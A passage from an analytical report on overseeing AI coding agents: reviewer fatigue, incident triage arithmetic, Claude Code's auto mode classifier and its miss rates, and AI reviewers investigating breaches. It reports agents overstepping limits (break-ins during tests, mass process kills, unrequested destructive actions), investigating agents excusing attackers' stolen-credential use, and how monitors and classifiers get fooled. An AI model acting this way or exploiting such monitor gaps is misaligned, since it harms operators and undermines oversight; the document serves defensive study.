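reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − capacity))

Reliability is the chance of catching a dangerous action, *n* is the number of actions the reviewer has handled so far, and capacity is the number they can handle before their reliability starts to fall. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th action. By the 45th, reliability has fallen to 60%, and from the 65th onwards it stays at 20%.

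Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents. Most were hard to judge, and 83 needed either a person's approval or a block. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen score went ahead automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer gets everything |
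|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |

Sending every action to the reviewer stops the automatic check from letting any through. But harmless actions then take up the time when the reviewer is reliable, so more of the dangerous ones arrive after that time has ended. The absolute figures are high because the automatic check was weak on these difficult actions.

Turan's result comes from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, not one fitted to people. The result depends on that curve, because if reliability stayed constant, sending the reviewer more actions would never let more danger through. The evidence for a decline is mixed. Anthropic's testers seemed to get worse during a session, but the Swedish nurses and the breast-screening specialists showed no clear decline. Turan's reviewer also starts out perfect and never takes a break, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the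 dangerous commands even early on.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a mathematical model of when an AI system should hand cases to a busy person, assumes the opposite, that the person's work stays equally good however long the queue gets. It suggests fatigue as a topic for future research, since too much escalation might tire the person and cause mistakes as well as delay. A study that fitted the curve to real reviewers would be more useful than either assumption.

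In Turan's model, harmless items do damage only because the reviewer handles them before the dangerous ones. If the reviewer took the riskiest items first, extra items at the end of the list would do no damage. Operators can't do much to reorder approval prompts, which arrive when the agents need them, but in an emergency they can choose which log to open first.

### Four hundred sessions and thirty minutes

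Suppose a company finds that one of its agents has been sending customer records to an outside server. Another 400 sessions are running, and some may be doing the same. Six responders are available, and each needs four minutes to read a session's recent log. The company wants to decide about all 400 within 30 minutes.

reviews possible = 6 × 30 ÷ 4 = 45

That is about 11% of the list, and slightly less in practice, because some reviews will be left unfinished and someone has to coordinate. Reading all 400 logs would take the six responders nearly four and a half hours. If only one session is harmful and the responders open logs at random, they have about an 11% chance of opening its log.

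Responders can do much better by using facts they can look up without reading a log. One is what each session can reach, so a session with the password to a live database comes before one that can only change its own temporary files. Another is whether somebody can undo what the session does. *SARC* calls the time in which an action can still be undone without mounting cost its reversibility window. That window may be days for a deleted file with a backup but only seconds for a leaked password. If a session's window is shorter than its likely wait for a reviewer, responders should pause it first because the review will come too late.

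Speed also matters, since an agent that sends out a thousand records a minute needs attention before one that sends ten. So does similarity to the known fault, because a session with the same model, task and tools as the bad one is more likely to be bad than an unrelated session. The quiet checkpoint that OpenAI found late in July suggests that the amount of activity is a poor substitute for these four criteria.

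Access, reversibility and speed determine the harm a bad session does per minute, *h*. Similarity affects the chance that it is bad, *p*. To see how to combine them, suppose session A takes *a* minutes to review and session B takes *b* minutes. Reading A first leaves B running for another *a* minutes, at an expected cost of *a* × *p* × *h*, using B's values of *p* and *h*. Reading B first leaves A running for *b* minutes, and the cost follows in the same way. Comparing the two costs shows that A should come first if

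(p × h ÷ a) for session A > (p × h ÷ b) for session B

Responders should start with the session that has the highest expected harm per minute divided by the time it takes to review. If every review takes four minutes, the order depends only on expected harm per minute. A session with a 10% chance of doing $100 of harm a minute (an expected $10) then comes before one with a 1% chance of doing $500 a minute (an expected $5).

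*Respect Your Emotion* (2019) reached a similar rule for robots waiting for one operator, although it started from a theory of how people anticipate regret. Under this rule, the operator should first help the robots whose situation is worsening fastest. A simple rule is useful because ten waiting robots can be served in more than 3.6 million different orders.

Nobody can estimate *p* and *h* for each of 400 sessions in a few minutes, even with an AI reviewer to suggest a ranking. Responders can instead estimate them for groups, such as all sessions with the same model, task and access, and make one decision per group, provided their software can stop a whole group at once.

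Reading a few sessions from a group can show that the group is dangerous, but it can hardly ever show that the group is safe. If 5% of the sessions in a large group are harmful, ten accurate reviews have only a 40% chance of finding at least one of them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful, the responders would need to review about 300 sessions without finding a harmful one, and they have time for 45.

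### Stopping a session without reading it

The responders will have to decide about at least 355 sessions without reading them. For each one, let *p* be the chance that the session is harmful, *C* the cost of stopping a harmless one, and *H* the harm from leaving a bad one running. If they stop the session, they lose *C* only if it was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If they leave it running, the expected cost is p × H. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

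p × H > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose stopping a harmless session costs $2,000 in lost computing time and repeated work, and leaving a harmful one running does $200,000 of damage. The threshold is then 2,000 ÷ 202,000, so the responders should stop any session with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful.

| Chance that the session is harmful | Expected cost of leaving it | Expected cost of stopping it |
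|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200 | $1,998 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $1,980 |
| 5% | $10,000 | $1,900 |
| 20% | $40,000 | $1,600 |

A perfect review could save at most the smaller cost in each row, because without a review the responders would choose the option with that cost. Reviews are therefore most useful for sessions near the threshold and of little use for sessions that are almost certainly harmless. For the riskiest sessions, reviews are useful mainly for finding out which ones to restart, and that can wait until the sessions have been stopped.

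The rule can justify stopping processes because of alerts that operators have learned to ignore. In the earlier example of 10,000 processes, under 2% of the roughly 509 alerts were real. At these costs, stopping every flagged process without review would waste about $1 million, while leaving them all running would cause about $1.9 million of harm.

*H* should include only harm that a stop would still prevent. If a session has already sent out every record it can reach, stopping it achieves little, and responders' time is better spent changing passwords. *H* is also hard to estimate in a hurry. According to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, a survey by the monitoring company WanAware found that nine in ten IT leaders thought they could find rogue agents, but only 26% thought they could measure the impact within minutes. Companies would do better to estimate *C* and *H* for their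 main types of work before an emergency.

Some harms shouldn't be given a numerical value. *SARC* uses the same algebra to describe an agent that gains *G* from a risky action and incurs a penalty *M* if the action breaks a rule. Taking the action is worth the risk whenever the chance of a violation is below G ÷ (G + M), and even a very large penalty lowers that limit without bringing it to zero. *SARC* concludes that software should block such actions outright. Responders could similarly agree in advance to stop certain sessions, such as any that might endanger a patient, without first estimating *H*.

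The threshold for pausing a session is much lower if the pause saves its work. If a pause costs $50, mostly in delay, the threshold is 50 ÷ 200,050, or about one chance in 4,000. Pausing all 400 sessions would cost $20,000, a tenth of the harm that one bad session could do. If the responders thought there was more than about a one-in-ten chance that another bad session was running, pausing everything would have a lower expected cost than leaving everything running.

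Responders can do even better by treating groups differently. The chances and harms in the table are invented, but a responder could make similar guesses from the sessions' settings.

| Group | Sessions | Chance that each is harmful | H | Stop if the chance is above | Pause if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and task as the known fault, with internet access | 30 | 20% | $200,000 | 1% | 0.025% |
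| Same model, other tasks, with internet access | 70 | 2% | $200,000 | 1% | 0.025% |
| Other models that can change company files | 120 | 0.5% | $50,000 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Any model in a sealed test environment | 180 | 0.5% | $2,000 | 50% | 2.4% |

If the responders can only stop sessions outright, they should stop the first two groups without reviewing them. Stopping the 93 or so harmless sessions among those 100 would cost about $185,000, but stopping the other seven or so would prevent nearly $1.5 million of harm. The responders could then spend most of their 45 reviews on the third group, which is still running.

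If the responders can pause sessions and resume them later, they should pause the first three groups and let the 180 sealed sessions continue. The half-hour deadline then matters much less, because the sessions that could do the most damage are no longer running. The six responders would need about two and a half hours to read all 220 paused sessions, so the $50 has to cover that delay. But sub-agents may keep running after a pause, as Reid and colleagues warned about shutdowns, and interrupting an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data in a mess.

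The guesses about *p* are the weakest part of the method. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human responders may disagree as much. Many decisions don't need a precise figure, though. Stopping the first group's sessions would still be right if the 20% were 20 times too high. The second group's 2% is only twice the threshold, so two sensible responders could reach different decisions.

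### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI uses AI monitors to check its models' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and those people can end the experiment. Since the July incident, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if both time limits are met, up to an hour could pass before anyone pauses it.

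The rule requires staff to be certain before they let the activity continue. This sets the threshold in the stopping rule close to zero, which makes sense when a pause causes little disruption. Had the rule applied on 27 June, on-call staff would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because it was real. However, it's not certain that the rule would have covered that alert, which came from a network security tool, because OpenAI describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning.

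Thirty minutes is a reasonable time to investigate a slow problem but far too long for a fast one. At the rate Knight Capital was losing money in 2012, half an hour would have cost about $300 million. *SARC* would set a separate deadline for each kind of action, based on how long it stays reversible. In its worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system rejects it if nobody answers. Separate deadlines fit the risks better, but staff who have just woken up will find a single deadline easier to remember.

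The rule also matters when many alerts arrive together. One responder who takes four minutes per alert can clear seven in half an hour. If 67 severe alerts came in at once, the responder would have to pause the activity behind the other 60. This is a sensible way to handle overload, because reviewers who run out of time pause more activity instead of having to approve things they haven't read. But staff who keep pausing harmless experiments may come under pressure to declare alerts false too soon.

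OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond "within a short period of time", which it doesn't specify. *SARC* requires a similar default because, if actions go ahead whenever no operator is free, sending them to an operator makes no difference at the busiest times. People can acknowledge a page without fully waking, so an automatic stop would be safer if only a decision about the evaluation could cancel it.

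### The cost of stopping too much

Emergency medicine calls the two mistakes under-triage and over-triage. *Inter-hospital transfer of polytrauma and severe traumatic brain injury patients*, a Swiss study, defines under-triage as deciding not to send a severely injured patient to a major trauma centre, and over-triage as deciding to send someone who isn't severely injured. Leaving a harmful session running corresponds to under-triage, and stopping a harmless one to over-triage.

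Doctors deliberately accept more over-triage than under-triage. The American College of Surgeons wants under-triage of at most 5% but suggests that over-triage of up to 35% may be acceptable, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*. The same study reports that no inclusive trauma system meets the under-triage limit while keeping over-triage acceptable. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 72% and over-triage from 19% to 79%. At Denmark's four main trauma centres, over-triage was 81% to 95% for children, according to *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark*. By this measure, the responders who stopped 100 sessions to catch seven harmful ones would have over-triage of about 93%.

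Whether that is too high depends on how many wrong stops a company would accept to prevent one miss. Figures from a Swiss trauma centre, which called its trauma team for all car and truck passengers in certain accidents, show how to work this out. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* reports that dropping this criterion would have avoided 257 unnecessary calls but missed eight additional severely injured patients. That is about 32 unnecessary calls avoided for each additional patient missed. The centre should drop the criterion only if missing a patient is less than 32 times as bad as calling the team unnecessarily. At the 100-to-1 ratio in the AI example, the centre should keep it.

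*Prehospital Trauma Care in Disasters and Other Mass Casualty Incidents* explains that over-triage in a disaster also harms other patients, because it gives scarce resources to people who don't need them, while under-triage can delay treatment until it is too late. Frykberg (2002), in *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings*, found that only about one in eight survivors of six mostly indoor attacks was critically injured, so he preferred to judge the response by deaths among the critically injured. After the 1983 Beirut barracks bombing, 6% of all survivors later died, compared with 37% of the critically injured. An organisation reviewing its own emergency should likewise ask what share of the harmful sessions it stopped in time, since counting the many harmless ones would make almost any response look good.

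Earlier research had linked more over-triage with more deaths among critical patients. *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007) simulated hospitals after a mass-casualty event and found that more over-triage could raise or lower deaths, depending on its cause. In every scenario, the ratio of critical patients to treatment capacity mattered more than over-triage did. The actual number of harmful sessions per responder may similarly matter more than the number of harmless sessions marked urgent, though nobody has tested this for AI agents.

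Unlike a patient sent to a trauma centre, who immediately takes up surgeons' time, a stopped session takes up nobody's time until someone reviews it. Responders can therefore stop many sessions, as long as they are strict about which ones they read urgently.

Stopping everything can still be disruptive. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for isolating and restarting single agents, told IT Brew that it was like shutting down an entire assembly plant because one machine had a problem. He said that a rogue agent is usually just stuck in a loop that wastes money. If so, *H* is small for most faults, and stopping one agent is enough. A wide stop is easier to justify when responders don't yet know how far a fault has spread, and they can narrow it as they learn more. They should first restart the services that customers depend on and that have nothing in common with the fault,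 and restart the group that contained the bad session last.

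## Can an AI reviewer do the reading?

In the earlier example, six responders could read only 45 of 400 logs in half an hour. An AI reviewer is a model that reads other AI systems' actions or records and flags, blocks or ranks them. It could read all 400 logs in that time. Companies already use AI reviewers to check actions before agents carry them out, and to search records after something goes wrong. They have at least rough figures for how often the checks on single actions fail, but know much less about the searches.

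### How auto mode handles one action

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

When the agent wants to act, the software first checks whether the action needs a review. Reading and searching files go ahead without one because they can't change anything. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one that always allows a program for tidying code. Auto mode ignores the very broad rules that nearly half of users had written, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, since the user can inspect and undo them later. Shell commands, web requests, new sub-agents and changes outside the folder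 go to a classifier, which is another language model.

Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the results of earlier commands, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overreach when it saw this material. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen version, which includes both user messages and commands, the classifier can't tell whether an agent trying to delete a job the user never named looked up the job's name or made it up.

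The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it checks again, reasoning step by step. Both times, it compares the action with more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, switching off logging or changing other people's jobs. It then looks for an exception, and for evidence that the user authorised the action. The authorisation test is strict. "Clean up old branches" doesn't authorise an agent to delete the copies on a shared server, and an agent told to "cancel my job" isn't allowed to pick the job with the most similar name, which could be a colleague's.

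After a block, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person, or ends the session if it is running without a screen.

A long session can reach the second limit even if the agent does nothing wrong. In Anthropic's test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 5,000 harmless actions overnight would be wrongly blocked about 20 times. The operator would then find either a stopped session or a prompt about work that nobody had been following for hours.

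### What auto mode catches and misses

The second look makes auto mode much less annoying and somewhat less safe.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions let through | Simulated data leaks let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which employees' agents had gone too far, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

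Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting simulated attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, which cut the miss rate on these attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against expecting the same rate on real work, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses. In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. None of these figures comes from a random sample of real sessions.

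AI reviewers can help a lot when the agent itself is easy to mislead. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs hid instructions in the material that AI agents read. These attacks worked 19% of the time against an OpenAI model with no reviewer, and 6% of the time when Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, used its own AI reviewer. None of the 720 attempts against Anthropic's models in auto mode succeeded, but fewer than one in a thousand succeeded without it, so the test showed little about what auto mode added.

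In Anthropic's comparison from real use, flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm more often than flagged sessions in auto mode. Besides the selection of sessions, the grading is also a weakness. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it, and the gap between the two modes held at every level of severity. But auto mode's typical mistake is approving actions the user hadn't permitted. If the grading model also assumes permission that wasn't given, it will count some of the harm that auto mode let through as requested, and auto mode will look safer than it is.

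Block counts can also be misleading. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is useful there. But at a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are groups of programs that run together on a company's computers. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't report what the user had asked for, and one success can't show how many similar commands got through elsewhere. Still, someone on their sixtieth approval prompt could easily approve commands like these without checking them carefully.

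The same strictness could hinder an operator in an emergency. Auto mode's rules block vague orders to do something destructive to other people's jobs, such as telling an agent to stop "everything like the bad session". The operator would probably need to name the sessions, or use a stop control that doesn't depend on an agent.

### Searching the records in a hurry

An AI reviewer can miss evidence when it has to work fast, as Anthropic's hurried search of 141,000 evaluation transcripts shows. Its AI agent missed a set of transcripts that also came from tests with internet access, according to an Anthropic assessment that Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September 2026. The set contained the fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

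The agent never reached the fourth incident, apparently because it didn't look in the right place, so better reading would not have helped. No one could have noticed the gap from the report itself, because a report of three incidents looks the same whether or not the search was complete.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reading all 9.2 million by hand was not feasible, because one person spending a minute on each would have needed more than 70 years of forty-hour weeks. The wide first scan makes it less likely that another set of transcripts was missed, but the second stage still depends on Claude's judgement of what other Claude models did.

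Haste also affected Anthropic's conclusions. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote, and said it had done so because it wanted to disclose promptly.

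When Anthropic tested its current tools on the three main incidents, a monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards made a similar mistake. It would have missed the most worrying incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake. This supports the decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. New live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents, but Anthropic's summary doesn't identify the one it would have missed.

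Outside investigators ran into the same problem. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the break-in at Hugging Face, rests on six days of work by three people at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, together as long as 10,000 novels, according to Albergotti's *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (2026). They used AI agents to analyse the transcripts, at a cost equivalent to $400,000. Some of these agents sided with the agents they were investigating. One did not clearly describe a use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board the attacking agents were using to coordinate.

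Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", and a later test borrowed the name. *How good are slop-vestigators?* tested AI models on another incident, and the best recovered 51% of the findings. The models did better with more time, so a deadline can weaken an AI reviewer as well as a person. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the incident had come from inside an AI company, even when the researchers altered the data to point to Anthropic.

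Hugging Face's own responders had a better experience with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and that they ran on their own computers. They used it to build a timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, they sorted 17,600 actions into 6,280 clusters, and judged that doing this by hand was impractical because thousands of failed attempts hid the few that worked.

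Many of these questions had answers that someone could check, such as which credentials an attacker had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's responders found on 20 July, which confirms part of its investigation, though not necessarily the part that AI did. It hasn't published an error rate for the analysis. Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, so that safety filters don't lock them out and stolen credentials stay in-house. An operator who picks a model during an emergency also has no time to find out what it misses.

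OpenAI says its present monitoring, which uses AI reviewers to read models' reasoning, would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, the company also found that Codex's AI reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. Both claims are plausible, since until the breach OpenAI had mostly monitored its internal coding agents and not its research runs. But OpenAI tested these tools on an incident it already understood, and it doesn't report how many harmless runs they would have flagged that week. A page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on the alert of 27 June.

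### Judging the reviewer's silence

An operator who hands the logs to an AI reviewer still has to decide how far to trust it. The operator sees what the reviewer flags or blocks but not what it lets through, so trusting the reviewer raises the same problem as trusting any other monitoring tool.

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the AI reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as auto mode does. It will block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, and let about two dangerous actions through. Five in six blocks will be unnecessary because of the base-rate problem. A much worse reviewer that caught only half of the dangerous actions would block five, plus the same 40 harmless ones. The operator would see 48 blocks from the better reviewer and 45 from the worse one, and could hardly tell them apart. An operator who read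 the actions the better reviewer allowed, at a minute each, would find one dangerous action about every 80 hours.

Adding a second AI reviewer may not solve this. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how models treat another tool's evidence when they check code for security flaws. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each a flawed version and its repaired version, and gave models notes from an analysis program. Some notes were true. Others wrongly described a flawed function as containing the missing safety check, or a repaired function as lacking it. The results below are for one model, deepseek-chat.

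| Function | False note | Correct verdicts with a true note | Correct verdicts with the false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | "The check is there" | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired | "The check is missing" | 67% | 79% |

The false reassurance made the model miss more flaws, while the false warning made it more accurate. The warning sent the model to the line in question, where it found the check, but the reassurance gave it a reason to look elsewhere. In its answers, the model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false reassurances. Similarly, the students in the plant experiments kept relying on green lights when many of the red ones were false.

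Liu and Gao then fixed their prediction in advance and repeated the test on seven more models. In four of them, false reassurances lowered flaw detection by 13 to 19 percentage points. False warnings did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model versions they tested. Among the exceptions, one model flagged nearly every function as flawed, so neither kind of note affected it much, and another disputed reassurances at least as often as warnings.

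The models could usually have caught the false reassurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false warnings. Telling the model in the main task to treat reassurances as unverified seemed to work very well at first, but the gain was much smaller on new functions and could have been chance. Asking it to form its own view before seeing the notes helped little. Checking the claims in a separate step and showing the model the refuted ones raised its accuracy under false reassurances from 54% to 66% on new functions. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

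These were single functions in C and C++ with invented notes, so the size of the effect may differ for agents' logs. The direction still matters, because an operator in a hurry will be inclined to send the items one model flagged to a second model, and models already check those items well. The second model would be more useful on a sample of what the first one cleared, provided it doesn't see the first one's verdict.

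### Whether people should still approve actions

Amazon's security leadership and Anthropic argue that asking people to approve each action fails because they stop paying attention. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says that approvers start well, then do "an okay job, and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares them to emergency nurses who answer every alarm on their first day and become lax after weeks of false ones. Each shortcut that does no harm makes the next one seem normal, which resembles Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency.

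Brandwine would hold people responsible in another way. At Amazon, each agent has its own identity, the logs record whom it was acting for, and the person who deployed it is responsible for any damage. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, and each agent gets only the permissions its task needs. Brandwine has also found that agents do much better when told why an action is forbidden, because an agent told only "no" looks for another way to do the same thing. This responsibility may make people more careful before they start an agent, but once it is running, only the rules and permissions can stop a bad command, and Brandwine doesn't claim they are foolproof.

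Both companies also gain from agents that run without interruption. Anthropic reports that teams and businesses using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. But independent evidence on alarms and rare targets supports the companies' claims about approval.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that approval decays, but they blame the way companies design agents. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. The screen shows them what the agent produces, in the agent's order, rather than what they need to understand it. The less they do themselves, the less they know about the task and the worse they become at stepping in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the rare cases left to the person are the ones that need the most skill.

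Mitchell and colleagues add a risk specific to AI. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour plans that are easy to skim and make review even worse. They don't show that this has happened. They support automated checks for matters that need no judgement, as a supplement to human review. They argue that better explanations would not be enough, because people rarely read them closely and because explanations can be wrong or pull people towards the agent's answer. Their position paper reports no trial of its remedies on people supervising agents.

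The two sides mostly agree on how badly people do now, but disagree on whether better design would change that at a reasonable cost. The study in which people blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89% doesn't settle the disagreement, because the people used existing prompts. Yan's participants read plain descriptions and did much better, so design may matter a lot. But their task was easier, and nobody has compared auto mode with a redesigned human review on the same commands.

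Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest when auto mode returns control to a person. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, someone who has approved nothing for hours has to work out what the agent was trying to do and whether to allow it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but they have to anticipate those changes, because auto mode doesn't pause for an action that the classifier labels safe.

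## Which protections against rushed review work?

Even with an AI reviewer, a person still has to make some decisions, often at a bad moment. Organisations can protect those decisions by changing what reaches the person, how the person prepares, or how they stop a process afterwards. Researchers have run good experiments on a few of these protections, mostly with students in simulators. Others are supported by little more than a sensible argument.

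### Fewer and better alarms

If people answer alarms about as often as the alarms have proved worth answering, removing the useless ones should make them answer the rest. Boston Medical Center tried this on a cardiology ward. According to America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014), the monitors of 28 patients sounded more than 12,500 times a day, about 19 times an hour for each patient. A task force worked with clinicians to decide which alarms mattered, silenced those that didn't, and required staff to respond to all the others.

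Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%* reports that the hospital's main changes were widening the default heart-rate limits, adjusting the limits for individual patients, upgrading heart-rate alarms from warnings to crises, and adding a sound for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. During a six-week trial, alarms fell from 87,823 to 9,967 a week. The share of nursing staff who found the noise acceptable rose from zero to 64%. The hospital later started similar projects on all ten of its medical and surgical wards.

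These results compare one ward with itself two weeks earlier. Neither account gives the time nurses took to answer alarms, which the change should have improved. America's Essential Hospitals reports no incidents involving cardiac alarms afterwards, but that is weak evidence, because hospitals report so few such incidents that most wards would have had none anyway.

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a smaller reduction elsewhere. New default settings and a training session cut alarms in an intensive care unit by about 24% but did not improve nurses' attitudes or practices. To explain this, the researchers point to the type of patients, the complexity of the monitors and the lack of a unit policy on alarms. The size of the cut may also matter. If 10 alarms in 1,000 need action, removing 240 of the others raises the share that need action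 from 1% to 1.3%, which a nurse would hardly notice, while removing 890 raises it to 9%.

Two reviews disagree about how much these programmes achieve. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) associates programmes that combine several measures with fewer non-actionable alarms and safer monitoring. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 publications, which showed varied benefits and no proof that combined programmes work better than single measures. The publications also gave little direct evidence on how well staff watch patients or whether improvements last.

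The main danger of silencing alerts is silencing a real one. Doctors know which heart rhythms kill people, but nobody has a comparable list of dangerous behaviors for AI agents. Someone trimming OpenAI's alerts in June 2026 could reasonably have silenced warnings about odd network activity during a hacking test, which would have included the alert of 27 June. Recording silenced alerts and reading a sample would reduce this risk but use up some of the time saved.

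### Training with a tool that fails

Operators seldom see their monitoring tool fail, so trainers can make it fail deliberately. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants encountered wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during training, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. The first group checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training didn't eliminate insufficient checking.

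*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes a later, larger experiment in which 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The students had practised finding faults by hand for about four hours, and the researchers warned them all to check the aid. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one.

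| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had not seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. The length of the run of correct advice made no clear difference. Among students who worked for the full two hours, those who had seen an early failure looked up 97% of the readings needed for a proper check, compared with 92% for the others, and took no longer to do so.

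Checking more isn't a complete defence. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five seemed not to have taken the readings in. A record of which logs an operator opened can therefore make the operator look careful even if they didn't take in what the logs showed.

Practice with one kind of failure also doesn't prepare people for other kinds. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained one group with an aid that failed to announce two faults out of ten. When the aid later failed to announce a fault, 18% of this group missed it, compared with 80% of a group that had only received a warning. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, about three quarters of all participants followed it, and the two groups did equally badly. Training for operators of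 AI agents would therefore need to include both problems the monitoring tool doesn't flag and harmful processes it labels safe.

The untrained group improved after a single real miss. When the aid stayed silent a second time, only 22% of them missed the fault. People can apparently learn this quickly, and a miss in training does much less harm than one during an incident.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments don't really contradict this, because exposure to automation failures during training reduced errors without eliminating them. The closest evidence from people who use AI agents is a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which programmers fixed more hidden defects after seeing how their first solutions performed. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement may have come from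 practice.

Training of this kind takes a few hours and lowers trust in the aid. Students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly, and after 15 correct diagnoses it was still below that of students who had seen no failure. The drop is good if they trusted the aid too much. But an operator whose training tool fails twice in ten cases may learn to distrust a real tool that fails once in a hundred, so trainers should tell people the real tool's failure rate if anyone has measured it.

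### Planted test cases

Airport scanners can insert a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The software records whether the screener reports it, then reveals that it was a test. Managers can measure what share of these threats each screener catches, and screeners get practice with threats they would otherwise almost never see.

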